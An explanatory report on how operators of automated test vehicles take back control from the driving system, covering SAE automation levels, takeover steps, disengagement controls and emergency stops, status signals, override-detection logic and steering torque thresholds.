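# How the human operator of an automated test vehicle takes back control

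## What is a test vehicle, and what is its operator there to do?

An automated test vehicle is a car, van or truck that a company runs on public roads to develop a system meant to drive it without human help. For much of that work, a trained person sits in the driver's seat, watches both the road and the system, and takes over when the system makes a mistake or seems about to. This person's title varies across companies and rules (safety driver, test driver, fallback test driver, specialist), so this report uses "operator" for all of them.

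The system is an automated driving system, or ADS. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International, defines an ADS as hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. California has written the standard's vocabulary into its regulations. The driving task consists of steering, accelerating, braking, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others. It does not include choosing the destination or route. The word "sustained" excludes devices such as automatic emergency braking, which act only briefly and do not change the driver's job.

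The maker of an ADS usually designs it for a limited set of conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD), which can include types of road, speeds, weather, light and hours of the day. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Some conditions in an ODD can change quickly during a trip, as when it starts to rain or lane markings disappear.

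When the vehicle leaves its ODD, or a part that the ADS needs fails, a human or the ADS has to respond. SAE calls this response the fallback. A human can perform it by continuing to drive manually or by stopping. An ADS performs it by bringing the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot continue. The vehicle might stop on the road shoulder with its hazard lights flashing or, if the failure rules out anything better, in its lane.

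SAE's levels sort systems by who does which of these jobs. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, while the human watches the road and responds to what happens. At Level 3, the ADS performs the whole driving task inside its ODD, and the human performs the fallback when the ADS requests it. At Level 4, which robotaxi developers are aiming for, the ADS performs the fallback too, so nobody has to be ready to drive. Level 5 is the same but without the limits of an ODD.

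### Three people in the driver's seat

Someone who sits behind the wheel while the automation steers may have any of three jobs, and people often confuse them.

| | Driver of a Level 2 car | User of a Level 3 production car | Operator of a Level 4 prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who steers and controls speed | The system | The ADS | The ADS |
| Must the human watch the road? | Yes, throughout | No | Yes, throughout |
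| What prompts the human to act | What the human sees | A takeover request, or an obvious fault in the vehicle | What the human sees; sometimes a request as well |

Level 2 is the simplest case. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the SAE standard, gives the rule of thumb that a person who is expected to pay attention is still driving, however much the car helps.

SAE International asks the user of a Level 3 car to be receptive, which requires less than watching. In the same way, people can hear a fire alarm without having watched it. After a Level 3 ADS issues a request to take over, it can keep driving for at least several seconds to give the user time to respond. The user must also react to faults that anyone in the seat would feel, such as a burst tyre, whether or not the ADS issues a request.

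The operator of an automated test vehicle must be ready to take over without waiting for an alarm. The California DMV's rules, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a test driver who sits in the driver's seat, monitors the driving environment, supervises the vehicle and its automated driving system (ADS), and can take over at any time and perform the fallback immediately. Industry guidance is similar. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019) adopts SAE's definition of a fallback test driver as someone specially trained to supervise prototypes in traffic, with a note that this role is different from that of a Level 3 user.

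The operator's minute-by-minute work therefore looks much more like that of a Level 2 driver. SAE International still classifies a supervised Level 4 prototype as Level 4, because the level depends on what the manufacturer intends the finished product to do. California's definition of an autonomous test vehicle similarly applies whether or not a human is supervising, so a company cannot avoid the testing rules by putting someone in the seat.

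Level 2 drivers always do part of the driving and can step in as early as they like, whereas test vehicle operators back up a system that its makers want to see drive without help. If operators take over at every awkward merge, the engineers learn little about how the ADS handles merges, but if they wait too long, a software error can cause a crash. Ordinary driving does not teach them to judge when to step in.

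### Why a Level 4 prototype still needs someone watching

A Level 4 ADS by definition needs no human, but a prototype still has a human operator because its level states only what its designers intend it to do. SAE International says that manufacturers assign levels rather than measure them, and that no set of tests could conclusively verify one. Road testing is supposed to find out whether the prototype can already do what its designers intend.

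This applies to the fallback as much as to ordinary driving. A finished Level 4 system has to detect its own failures, detect that it is leaving its ODD, and stop safely. In a prototype, all three functions are still being tested. A takeover request appears only if the ADS has detected a problem. If every sensor works but the software misreads the scene, the system may detect no fault, and the vehicle then continues without warning. The operator therefore has to watch the road as well as the display.

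Prototypes also introduce faults of their own. SAE International's guidance on testing them, J3018, advises testers to check that added hardware and software do not interfere with the original vehicle's systems, to monitor developmental software that performs safety-critical functions, and to record unexpected behaviour so that engineers can trace the cause. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium therefore gives the operator two duties: anticipating a failure and controlling the vehicle during one. Anticipating failures gets harder as the prototype improves, because they become rarer and the operator has to stay vigilant for longer between them.

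Even a company with long experience of automated driving can be surprised. In November 2026 California ordered Waymo, which runs robotaxis without anyone in the driver's seat, off the state's freeways. According to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026), the company linked the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. The order does not show whether a human in the seat would have done better. Still, if a company with Waymo's record can have this problem on a kind of road where it already ran driverless cars, a newer system needs close watching.

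Companies start with operators and withdraw them one place and one vehicle at a time. Nuro supplies the ADS for a robotaxi that Lucid builds and Uber will offer. *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nuro tested around the clock in the San Francisco Bay Area and Houston from December 2025, always with an operator, and received California's permit for driverless testing in May 2026. The companies announced the first driverless tests on public roads in late November, according to both Faisal and *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis* (Moon, 2026). Waymo follows the same order in new cities. In July it was testing in Charlotte with people at the wheel, according to WSOC-TV's *Specialists behind the wheel as Waymo tests driverless tech in Charlotte* (2026). The same month, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more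 cities* (Holt, 2026) reported that Waymo would remove its human supervisors in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver.

The other reason is that California law requires companies to test with an operator before they test without one. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) gives the required distance as 50,000 miles in each phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The state opened its roads to heavy automated trucks only in April 2026, so truck developers there still have many supervised miles to drive. By Faisal's count, only six companies may test in California with the driver's seat empty. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) reports more than 9 million test miles in the twelve months to November 2025, including miles with and without operators.

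### Who has the last word

SAE International advises against the word "control" because engineers, lawyers and the public use it differently, and because saying that a human "does not have control" can wrongly suggest that the human has lost all authority. An operator whose hands rest beside the wheel is not steering, but is still supposed to have final authority over where the vehicle goes.

Control authority is the power to determine what the steering, brakes and drive do when the operator and the automated system give conflicting commands. For the operator to have it, the vehicle must put the operator's commands first, and the operator must be able and ready to act. An operator who is asleep lacks control authority even if the override works perfectly, and so does an alert operator if the steering motor keeps following the computer.

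The usual expectations for how production cars return control do not fully apply to prototypes. SAE International expects a Level 3 ADS to hand over the driving task whenever the user asks, because the user may have felt a fault that the ADS does not monitor, such as a broken suspension part. A Level 4 ADS may delay the handover. In a tight curve, it might release the steering gradually as the user's steering shows that they are fully engaged again. In a tightly spaced convoy, it might leave the convoy first. Its designers may also rule out human fallback entirely to reduce the risk of a crash.

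Delaying the handover makes sense when a passenger who has been reading for half an hour suddenly grabs the wheel. On a test drive, however, the operator has been watching all along, and the ADS has not yet been proven to make sound decisions. A delay designed to protect a future customer could keep the operator from acting in time. SAE's standard imposes no requirements and does not settle whether a prototype should have such a delay. But California describes a test driver as someone who can take over "at any time", which is hard to reconcile with a vehicle that makes its operator wait.

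SAE's roles describe what people are supposed to do, but don't guarantee that they do it. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the fallback-ready user under the standard. *Human factors of transitions in automated driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) aims to describe what people actually do. It gives the driver's monitoring a value, alpha, between 0 and 1. When the automation handles both steering and speed, the same car with the same software can be in any of three driving states, depending on whether the driver monitors permanently (alpha = 1), some of the time, or not at all (alpha = 0).

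In these terms, an operator's task is to hold alpha at 1 for a whole shift. Some operators fail to do this. In 2018, the operator of an Uber test vehicle was looking away from the road when it was involved in a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. As a single number, alpha is also only a rough measure of attention, because an operator can look straight ahead, see every car, and still miss that the ADS is not slowing down for one of them.

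### The steps of a takeover

A takeover is the whole transition from the ADS driving to the human driving. Lu and colleagues classify such transitions by who starts them, whether they are necessary and who is in control afterwards. An operator may take over by choice, for instance to end a test run, or because the ADS has asked. The hardest case is a necessary takeover that the operator has to start unprompted. It has five steps: the operator notices the problem, decides to intervene and acts; the vehicle yields control; and the operator stabilises it.

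Suppose an ADS is driving a test vehicle at 65 mph in the middle lane of a freeway. A car in the right-hand lane moves into the gap ahead and brakes. The ADS should slow down but does not, perhaps because its software still places the other car in the right-hand lane. At this speed the vehicle covers about 29 metres a second.

The operator has to notice both the car cutting in and the ADS's failure to respond. The operator can fail by looking away at the wrong moment or, less obviously, by seeing the car and assuming that the ADS has detected it too. That assumption is natural after a hundred cut-ins that went smoothly.

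The operator then decides whether to take over. The ADS may simply brake later than a human would, and an operator who has often seen it do so will be inclined to wait another half-second. Waiting can be the right choice, but it can also use up the remaining gap. To decide well, the operator needs to know how this software version normally behaves. SAE International recommends pairing novices with experienced testers so that the novices learn the appropriate reactions.

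The operator acts by pressing the brake, turning the wheel or taking over in some other way. Failures at this step are physical. The operator's foot may be too far from the pedal, the first touch may be too light for the vehicle to register, or the operator may swerve toward a lane that another car already occupies.

After the operator's input, the vehicle has to yield control. It may ignore the input, respond late, or give up only part of the driving task. Giving up too much is just as dangerous. If pressing the brake switches off the whole ADS, automatic steering stops too, and an operator who believes the ADS is still steering leaves the car with nobody steering. Lu and colleagues allow for moments when neither the human nor the automation performs one of the control tasks. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium wants operators to learn to recognise whether the ADS is engaged, to avoid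 confusion over who is responsible for driving.

The situation is still dangerous because the operator is braking hard in traffic with a vehicle close behind, and the wheels may still be turned from the ADS's last steering command. Braking too hard can cause a rear-end collision, and jerking the steering wheel can send the car out of its lane. The takeover is complete only when the operator has the vehicle steady, in a safe position and at a speed that suits the traffic, which may be several seconds after the ADS disengages.

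## What can the operator do to take back control?

When a car cuts in and the ADS fails to slow down, the operator can end automated driving in several ways. Pressing the brake, turning the wheel or pressing the accelerator usually switches the ADS off and also changes the vehicle's speed or direction. A button, a knob or the seat-belt buckle only switches the ADS off, so the operator still has to brake or steer. An emergency stop may halt the vehicle or only cut the power to its wheels, depending on who built it.

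### Uber's 2018 test vehicle

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the Uber crash in Tempe, gives the fullest public account of an operator's controls. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 SUV to which Uber had added its own ADS.

To engage the ADS, the operator pulled up a red knob on the centre console, beside the shift lever, and then pushed a silver button behind the knob. This worked only on routes Uber had mapped in advance. Uber also prohibited automated driving in heavy rain and snow, but relied on the operator to follow that rule.

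The operator could switch the ADS off immediately by braking, steering, accelerating, pushing the red knob back down or unlatching the seat belt. Because the ADS had been doing all the driving, an operator who braked also had to steer from that moment.

Engaging is harder than disengaging in other prototypes too. *Our Approach to System Safety*, an undated description of a truck prototype called ARC, explains that the driver has to arm the system before engaging it, which helps to prevent unintended activation. The system also runs a health check before the driver can engage it. An accidental disengagement is easier to correct than an accidental engagement, provided that the operator notices it.

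Uber told its operators to hover with their hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal. From there they could steer or brake almost at once, but they had to reach to the console for the knob. Uber also required them to inspect the disengagement button before each trip. AB Dynamics' *Important Safety Instructions Driving Robots* (2024) sets a stricter routine for robots that operate a test car's steering wheel and pedals. The user must secure the emergency stop within the driver's easy reach, then press and reset it every time the system powers up.

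### Brake, steering wheel and accelerator

Braking is usually the right response to a hazard ahead, because it ends automated driving and widens the gap in one movement. Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026) for its robotaxi based on the Hyundai Ioniq 5 lists braking as one way for the operator to regain manual control. Torc's safety report (2024) does the same for its automated trucks. Bot Auto's *First Responder Interaction Plan*, written for police and fire crews in Texas, says a light press of the brake is enough to take control of the company's trucks.

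Braking can lead to a rear-end collision, and it can also leave the steering unattended. In a vehicle like Uber's, an operator who brakes in a bend without holding the wheel may let the car drift toward the outside of the bend. Gripping the wheel before braking, or at least at the same time, is safer.

Turning the wheel is appropriate when the vehicle is drifting out of its lane or heading for something it could steer around. The operator needs to know that the space alongside is free, but may have no time to check. In one case the NTSB recorded, an oncoming vehicle entered the lane of an Uber test vehicle, and the operator took over, steered away and struck a parked car. That may well have been better than a head-on collision, but a successful takeover can still end in a crash. An operator who takes over by steering must also control the speed, and may not yet have a foot on a pedal.

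How firmly the operator has to turn the wheel depends on the threshold the designers chose. Bot Auto describes "a quick and light steer" as sufficient. An operator who grips the wheel just to be ready could disengage such a system by accident.

The accelerator is the least consistent of the three. Pressing it disengages the ADS in the Uber, Motional and Torc vehicles, but Bot Auto doesn't include it in its list of ways to disengage the ADS in trucks with a safety driver. That list is for emergency crews rather than test drivers, so it may be incomplete. Still, an operator shouldn't assume that pressing the accelerator will disengage the ADS.

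Habits from ordinary driving make this worse. In a car with cruise control, a driver can usually press the accelerator to speed up briefly, and the system resumes when the driver lets go. In Uber's vehicle, pressing the accelerator ended automated driving, so an operator who only wanted the ADS to move through a junction sooner would also have switched off its steering.

Accelerating is the right choice when the ADS slows down for no reason in fast traffic. *Cooperative and Highly Automated Driving Safety (CHAD) Study* (Rakotonirainy, Glaser and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in which 73 members of the public sat behind the wheel of ZOE2, an automated Renault Zoe, on a closed track in Australia. When the car prompted them to take over, they used the accelerator more often than any other control.

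The planned requests came at preset points on the track, so the operator often had no reason to slow down. Rakotonirainy and colleagues expect the best action to be different in traffic where keeping the current speed would be inappropriate. An operator who takes over unprompted has often just seen a hazard ahead, and pressing the accelerator would then make things worse. This is presumably why Uber wanted the operator's foot above the brake.

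### Buttons, the seat belt and the gear selector

A disengage button is best for a takeover that isn't urgent, such as the end of a test run. The operator can take hold of the wheel, match the pedal to the current speed, and press the button without disturbing the vehicle's path. Motional puts the button on the steering wheel, so the operator does not have to reach for it.

In an emergency, pressing a button before braking wastes time. At 65 mph, a half-second delay in reaching the brake means the vehicle travels about 15 metres further before the operator starts braking.

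Bot Auto gives its operators two ordinary buttons for taking back control. One is the truck's existing cruise control cancel button, which an experienced truck driver can probably find without looking. The other is a touch button that both engages and disengages the ADS. Combining the two functions saves space, but an operator who is wrong about the current mode could switch the ADS on while trying to switch it off, which can't happen with the cancel button.

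Unlatching the seat belt switched off Uber's ADS, presumably to stop an operator from leaving the seat while the vehicle drove itself. It is a poor way to take over on purpose because it occupies a hand that should be on the wheel and leaves the operator unrestrained when a crash is most likely. AB Dynamics requires everyone in a robot-controlled vehicle to wear a seat belt.

Changing gear is mainly useful once the vehicle has stopped. Bot Auto tells emergency crews dealing with a driverless truck that has already pulled over to set the parking brake by pulling out two dashboard buttons, then select neutral. Shifting a moving truck into neutral would disconnect the engine but would not slow or steer the truck, and it would remove the engine braking that heavy vehicles rely on downhill. Applying the parking brake at speed could lock the wheels. An operator who has taken over in some other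 way can use the parking brake and neutral to secure the truck before climbing out.

### What stays on after a takeover

Other systems may still brake the car after the operator switches off the ADS. In Uber's vehicle, switching off the ADS turned Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking back on. These were off whenever the ADS was driving because Volvo and Uber considered them incompatible with it, partly because their radars and the ADS's used the same frequencies. The airbags and seat-belt tensioners worked whether the ADS or a human was driving.

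The Volvo system was a limited backup. According to the NTSB, it could prevent a collision with another vehicle if their speeds differed by no more than 31 mph, and its protection for pedestrians and cyclists worked up to 43 mph. Uber allowed its ADS to drive at 45 mph. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's warning and braking available during automated driving too. Motional has an emergency braking system that runs alongside the ADS with its own sensors and control hardware.

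### Emergency stops

A disengage button hands the driving to a person, whereas an emergency stop is meant to stop the vehicle. Motional has a separate button for each, with the disengage button on the steering wheel and a red stop button elsewhere.

Stopping is nearly always safe on a test track or a campus path, but in a live freeway lane it turns the test vehicle into an obstacle. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test vehicles had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode, not counting the one in Tempe. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test vehicle. The NTSB does not attribute these to emergency stops, but they suggest that following drivers cannot be relied on to react in time.

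Torc takes a similar view of its finished trucks, which should stop in their lane only if something such as a flooded road, a broken axle or heavy traffic keeps them from getting out of the way. For an operator, too, driving to the shoulder makes more sense than pressing the red button if the brakes and steering still respond. The button is for when they don't respond or the operator can't drive. In the ARC truck, both the driver and the test engineer can reach it.

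Some emergency stops do not apply the brakes. *ZeloS* (2025) describes two ways to stop the German research vehicle of that name. Someone can trigger a "safe stop" through the user interface, which puts all the drive modules into a safe state. A separate switch on the vehicle, or a wireless remote, removes the drive torque. The motors then stop pushing the vehicle, but a vehicle that is already moving quickly can still roll a long way.

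*OpenPodcar2* (2026) describes a small research vehicle with a dead man's handle, a control that stops the vehicle when the person holding it lets go. It cuts power to the drive motor directly, without relying on the software. The experimenter can sit in the vehicle or walk some distance away, connected to it by a wire. The handle stops the vehicle if the person faints, but on a freeway, a loose grip would leave a vehicle without power in traffic. A control's name is not a reliable guide to what it does. In this vehicle, "e-stop" means a message that the software sends when its network fails, without anyone pressing anything.

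### When the system starts the takeover

Sometimes the ADS gives up control before the operator has done anything. Uber's system did this in two ways, depending on whether it could predict that automated driving would end.

If the vehicle was about to leave the mapped area, the operator heard an alert while the ADS was still driving, so an operator who responded could take over with time to spare. If the operator did nothing, a second alert sounded when the ADS disengaged, and the vehicle began to slow gradually. This gave an inattentive operator a little more time to take over, but it did not move the vehicle out of traffic.

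A sensor error or a seemingly harmless fault, such as a problem with data recording, could also end automated driving suddenly. The only alert came as the ADS disengaged, so the operator had to be ready to steer and control the speed immediately.

About 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, the operator heard an alert that the ADS was disengaging and took manual control 3 seconds later. At Uber's maximum speed of 45 mph, a vehicle covers about 60 metres in 3 seconds. The operator re-engaged the ADS after another 10 seconds. Motional is more cautious after an incident or a significant fault and does not let its car drive itself again until someone has reviewed the problem and cleared it.

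ZOE2 gave its drivers more help than this. It displayed a graphic and sounded an alarm while still driving, and if nobody responded, it stopped at the side of the road. A few participants never took over. Rakotonirainy and colleagues do not know why, but suggest these participants may have been curious to see what would happen. A trained operator should not do this in traffic.

Even after Uber's ADS recognised an emergency, it did not alert the operator for one second. It also delayed braking during that second, partly so that the operator could take over. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact. Torc trains its operators to take over whether or not they hear an alert.

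### How the operator can tell who is driving

An operator who is mistaken about whether they or the system is driving may leave the wheel unattended or resist commands they did not expect. Under US federal guidance, as reproduced by The Robot Report, the vehicle should have indicators showing when the system is working properly, driving, unavailable, malfunctioning, or requesting that the human take over.

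Torc shows its operator only three states: not available, not engaged and engaged. A sound marks every change between engaged and not engaged, so the operator can hear an accidental disengagement without looking at the display. Details of any malfunction go to a second crew member, called the safety conductor. This keeps the operator's eyes on the road, but it requires two people in the truck, and Uber had only one person in each vehicle at the time of the crash.

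Uber also asked its operators to record takeovers if possible. When an operator disengaged the ADS, the tablet on the centre console displayed two icons for 10 seconds, one for takeovers in potentially hazardous situations and one for takeovers in harmless ones, usually because the ADS had done something odd. But the operator is still steadying the vehicle during those 10 seconds, and a prompt that disappears encourages them to look at the tablet too soon. At Torc, the safety conductor notes the moments that engineers should review.

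Research vehicles often give the operator more information. ZOE2 has a light on its mode button that changes when automated driving becomes available, and an extra screen, mainly for the expert driver, that displays what the vehicle has sensed. The operator could see on such a screen that the ADS has missed the car cutting in, but would have to look away from that car to do so.

The simulator in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) combines dashboard lights, voice messages, sounds and text. It also rates the vehicle's awareness of its surroundings as excellent, medium or poor. A drop to "poor" would be a useful early warning in fog, but an "excellent" rating is less informative because it may still appear when the ADS has misidentified an object with high confidence.

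*Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025) recommends continuously informing the driver of the system's status and using alerts that combine sight, sound and touch. It also recommends that alerts intensify in stages without annoying the driver. The evidence comes from production cars whose users may look away from the road. For operators who should already be watching the road, sound and vibration are probably more useful than another display.

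Companies do not yet use the same lights to show an automated vehicle's status. Mercedes-Benz and BMW use turquoise lights on the steering wheels and exteriors of their Level 3 cars. Bot Auto puts a blue light below each mirror, which stays lit while the ADS is driving. On the driverless trucks described in Kodiak's *First Responder Interaction Plan*, flashing amber beacons show that a stopped truck is immobilised. Exterior lights are mostly for police and other road users, who cannot hear the sounds in the cab.

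### How the designs compare

The table lists the controls and signals in eight vehicles. A dash does not mean that the vehicle lacks the feature. Bot Auto's plan is undated, but Texas DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the state's index of such plans, listed one from the company in February 2026.

| Vehicle | Ways to disengage the ADS | Emergency stop | Signals of who is driving |
|---|---|---|---|
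| Uber's Volvo, 2018 (NTSB) | Brake, steering, accelerator, red knob, seat belt | – | Sound when the system disengages |
| Torc truck | Brake, steering, accelerator, button | – | Display with three states; sound when the ADS engages or disengages |
| Motional robotaxi | Brake, steering, accelerator, button on the wheel | Red button halts the car | – |
| Bot Auto truck | Brake, steering, cruise-control cancel button, touch button, big red button | – | Blue exterior light |
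| ARC truck (*Our Approach to System Safety*) | Steering, brake | Button within reach of driver and engineer | – |
| ZOE2 research car (Rakotonirainy and colleagues) | Accelerator (the most used), other controls | – | Screens and lit mode button; alarm for takeover requests |
| *ZeloS* research vehicle | – | Switch or wireless remote removes drive torque; the user interface triggers a separate safe stop | – |
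| *OpenPodcar2* research vehicle | – | Dead man's handle cuts motor power | – |

Braking or steering takes back control in all five company vehicles, so an operator who changes employers can rely on the brake and the steering wheel most. The effect of a red control varies more between vehicles. An operator who presses the red button in Motional's car can expect the car to stop. In a Bot Auto truck, the big red button disengages the ADS, and the operator has to be ready to drive. To use the ADS again, the operator must pull the button up and wait for the touch button to turn green.

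## How does the vehicle decide whose command to follow?

An operator who turns the wheel of a test vehicle is usually pushing against an electric motor that is steering for the ADS. Force on the wheel may mean the operator is taking over, but it may also come from a hand resting on the rim or a pothole jolting the front wheels. The vehicle's electronics must classify the force as a takeover or not within a fraction of a second, using a rule that engineers wrote beforehand.

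### From the ADS to the wheels

An ADS works out a path and a speed, converts them into commands and sends these to the drive-by-wire system. Carnegie Mellon University explains that drive-by-wire lets software steer, brake, accelerate and change gear, and also sends the software data on the vehicle's current state. The ADS needs this data to check, for example, whether the front wheels have reached the requested angle.

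Testers can buy drive-by-wire as a kit for an ordinary car. According to RoboticsTomorrow's *The Industry-Leading Drive-by-Wire Kit*, more than 500 vehicles carry Dataspeed's kit. It adds no actuators, so it has to work through parts already in the car, such as the power-steering motor. The kit lets the ADS request either a steering-wheel angle or a turning radius, and either a brake position or a speed (Dataspeed, 2019).

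In a car with ordinary power steering, a metal column connects the steering wheel to the front wheels. The steering motor turns both, so the operator can see and feel what the ADS is doing. Steer-by-wire cars have no such connection, so software alone determines whether turning the steering wheel has any effect.

A torque sensor in the steering column measures the twist between the steering wheel and the motor. If nobody is holding the wheel, the sensor reads close to zero even while the motor is turning it. If a hand pushes the wheel or holds it still, the reading rises. The wheel's angle would be less useful for detecting a hand, because it changes whether the operator or the motor is steering.

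A sensor measures how far the operator has pressed the accelerator pedal. For the brake, the electronics can use either pedal travel or brake fluid pressure. The ADS also raises this pressure when it brakes, so a system that relies on pressure alone has to subtract the pressure the ADS requested.

### The rule

In the rule below, which is a basic version, each control has its own threshold, T, and minimum duration, D.

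```
repeat many times a second:
    if latch is OFF:
        carry out the ADS's commands
        if steering torque > T_steer for longer than D_steer
           or brake pedal travel > T_brake for longer than D_brake
           or accelerator travel > T_accel for longer than D_accel:
               release steering, brakes and drive to the operator
               sound the disengagement alert
               set latch ON
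    if latch is ON:
        ignore the ADS's commands
        if the operator presses ENGAGE
           and all three inputs are below their thresholds
           and the health check passes:
               set latch OFF
```

Engineers choose which inputs count as an override. NVIDIA's *DriveWorks SDK Reference*, a manual for software that connects an ADS to a vehicle, describes a function for selecting any combination of accelerator, steering, brake and gear. A developer could therefore build a test vehicle in which turning the wheel does not count as an override.

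The minimum duration filters out brief jolts, but it also delays every real takeover. At 65 mph, the vehicle travels about 3 metres in a tenth of a second. A designer can set a shorter delay for the brake than for the steering, because a pothole can move the steering wheel but doesn't press the brake pedal.

The rule above releases all the controls at once, but some vehicles release only part of the driving task. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) gives examples from interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot or its more capable FSD Beta, both Level 2 systems. Some tapped the accelerator when the car hesitated at a junction, and the car then completed the turn by itself. Touching the brake switched the whole system off. Partial release avoids leaving the steering unattended, but the driver has to remember what each pedal does. A test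 operator who may have to act in half a second is probably better off with a single rule for every control.

According to Level Five Supplies, which sells Dataspeed's kit, the inactive kit disconnects completely from the car's data network rather than just ignoring commands, leaving only the factory controls. The seller also lists a firmware update that adds an optional alert for intentional disengagements. Earlier alerts covered only unintentional overrides, timeouts and faults.

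The latch stops the ADS from re-engaging by itself. Without it, an operator who swerved around a cyclist and then relaxed their grip could find the ADS steering again, even though it had never detected the cyclist. In NVIDIA's software, an override sets a flag, and the ADS cannot engage until a command clears it. The same command also clears recoverable faults, so code that sends it automatically to clear faults would also clear the operator's override. It would be safer to clear an override only when the operator presses the engage button.

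The requirements can be looser for Level 2 production cars, where assistance may resume after the driver overrides it. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum that writes vehicle regulations for much of the world. Its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers Level 2 systems, defines an override as an action by which the driver intervenes "temporarily".

### How hard should the operator have to push?

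The steering threshold is the hardest number to choose. On a steering wheel 38 cm across, a hand weighing about 400 grams produces about 0.7 newton metres (N m) of torque if it hangs from the side of the rim. A threshold of 0.2 N m, which takes a force of about 1 newton at the rim to reach, would therefore disengage the ADS whenever the operator rested a hand there. A threshold of 5 N m would prevent this, but the operator would have to push with about 26 newtons, the weight of 2.7 kg, to disengage the ADS.

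Several of the Tesla users had disengaged the system by accident. Their cars checked that drivers were paying attention partly by sensing torque on the wheel, so drivers nudged it, and too strong a nudge counted as an override. One driver pointed out that this can happen in a bend, which leaves the car halfway round with no automatic steering. Another said the system would also disengage if it jerked the wheel while the driver's hands were on it. This makes sense mechanically, because the sensor registers a difference in torque whether the hand or the motor causes it.

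Other interviewees had the opposite problem. One rested a hand on the wheel and still got a warning that no hand was there. Drivers therefore had to push on the wheel hard enough to show they were present but not hard enough to take over. One hovered a hand over the wheel to avoid disengaging by mistake, much as Uber told its operators to do. Checking attention with a camera avoids this conflict because the operator then needs to push on the wheel only to steer.

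Nordhoff and De Winter recruited their interviewees through online Tesla communities, and 91% were men, so the interviews are better evidence of how accidental disengagements happen than of how often. They also show why the motor's strength matters. One driver, with an elbow on the armrest and one hand on the wheel, described a swerve forceful enough to bend the driver's wrist and pull the arm off the armrest.

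Regulators limit how low and how high the steering override threshold can be, though not always in numbers. For Level 3 lane-keeping systems, the UN clause reproduced in Law Insider's *System override* requires that steering input override the system when the input exceeds "a reasonable threshold designed to prevent unintentional override". The manufacturer must justify its chosen threshold to the body that tests the vehicle. For automatic emergency steering, UNECE requires that the driver be able to override the system with no more than 50 newtons of force.

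On a 38 cm wheel, 50 newtons is about 9.5 N m, or more than ten times the torque of the hanging hand. This is the maximum, so a manufacturer may choose a much lower force. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for alternate wording of the draft UN R79 ACSF provisions* (2016) records that OICA, the carmakers' international association, proposed objective thresholds of this kind when a draft required only that systems suppress "excessive intervention". All these rules govern the approval of production vehicles, but they give the maker of a prototype a starting point.

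Engineers can also use steering power, which is torque multiplied by the speed at which the wheel turns. It distinguishes a resting hand from an evasive swerve better than torque alone does, because a resting hand pushes steadily while a swerve combines a hard push with fast movement. It works less well in a bend, where the motor is moving the wheel under the resting hand.

Whatever the threshold, the motor should not stop resisting too abruptly. An operator pushing hard against 4 N m of resistance will turn the wheel too far if the resistance suddenly disappears. Fading it out over a short time prevents this, but the motor then resists for slightly longer.

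### Taking turns or steering together

The rule described so far is a form of traded control, in which either the ADS or the operator steers. The alternative is shared control, in which both apply torque to the steering wheel and the torques add. If the ADS applies 2 N m to the left and the operator applies 3 N m to the right, the net torque is 1 N m to the right. The operator can feel what the ADS is doing and correct it without switching it off.

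*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared shared control and traded control in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, wore virtual-reality headsets and held a motorised steering wheel. The car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h along a two-way rural road and had to overtake slower traffic. Participants could steer but not brake or accelerate. After a manual run, each participant did four runs with shared control and four with traded control, in random order. At some point in every automated run, the automation steered toward a motorcyclist without warning, and the participant had to steer away.

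In the traded version, the automation gave up the steering when the driver's torque exceeded 0.2 N m and gradually resumed once the torque had stayed below that level for more than one second. This rule has no latch to keep the driver in control. That suited an experiment with repeated corrections but would be a poor choice for a test vehicle, because a driver who relaxes after avoiding the motorcyclist soon returns the steering to the automation that caused the problem.

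Drivers reacted more slowly with traded control than with shared control, by 1.33 standard deviations, and their strongest push on the wheel was harder by 0.57 standard deviations. They also came somewhat closer to hitting the motorcyclist, measured by the time left before a collision. The two versions did not differ clearly in how smoothly the car moved or how much the driver's torque opposed the automation's.

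Part of the difference in reaction time may come from how George and colleagues measured it. Under shared control, they stopped timing when the driver's torque began to conflict with the automation's, while under traded control they stopped when the driver gained authority over the steering. Their method may also have inflated the number of takeovers under shared control, because each new conflict between the torques counted as one. It is less likely to explain the better safety margin. But neither version represented the state of the art, and George and colleagues chose them to provoke different reactions.

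In the questionnaires, participants tended to report more control with shared steering. Some disliked how abrupt takeovers were in the traded version and the effort of readjusting afterwards. Drivers who reacted more slowly reported having more control, the reverse of what the researchers expected. This may be because a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which the driver notices more. For a test programme, this means that an operator's impression of having been in control is weak evidence of whether the takeover was quick enough.

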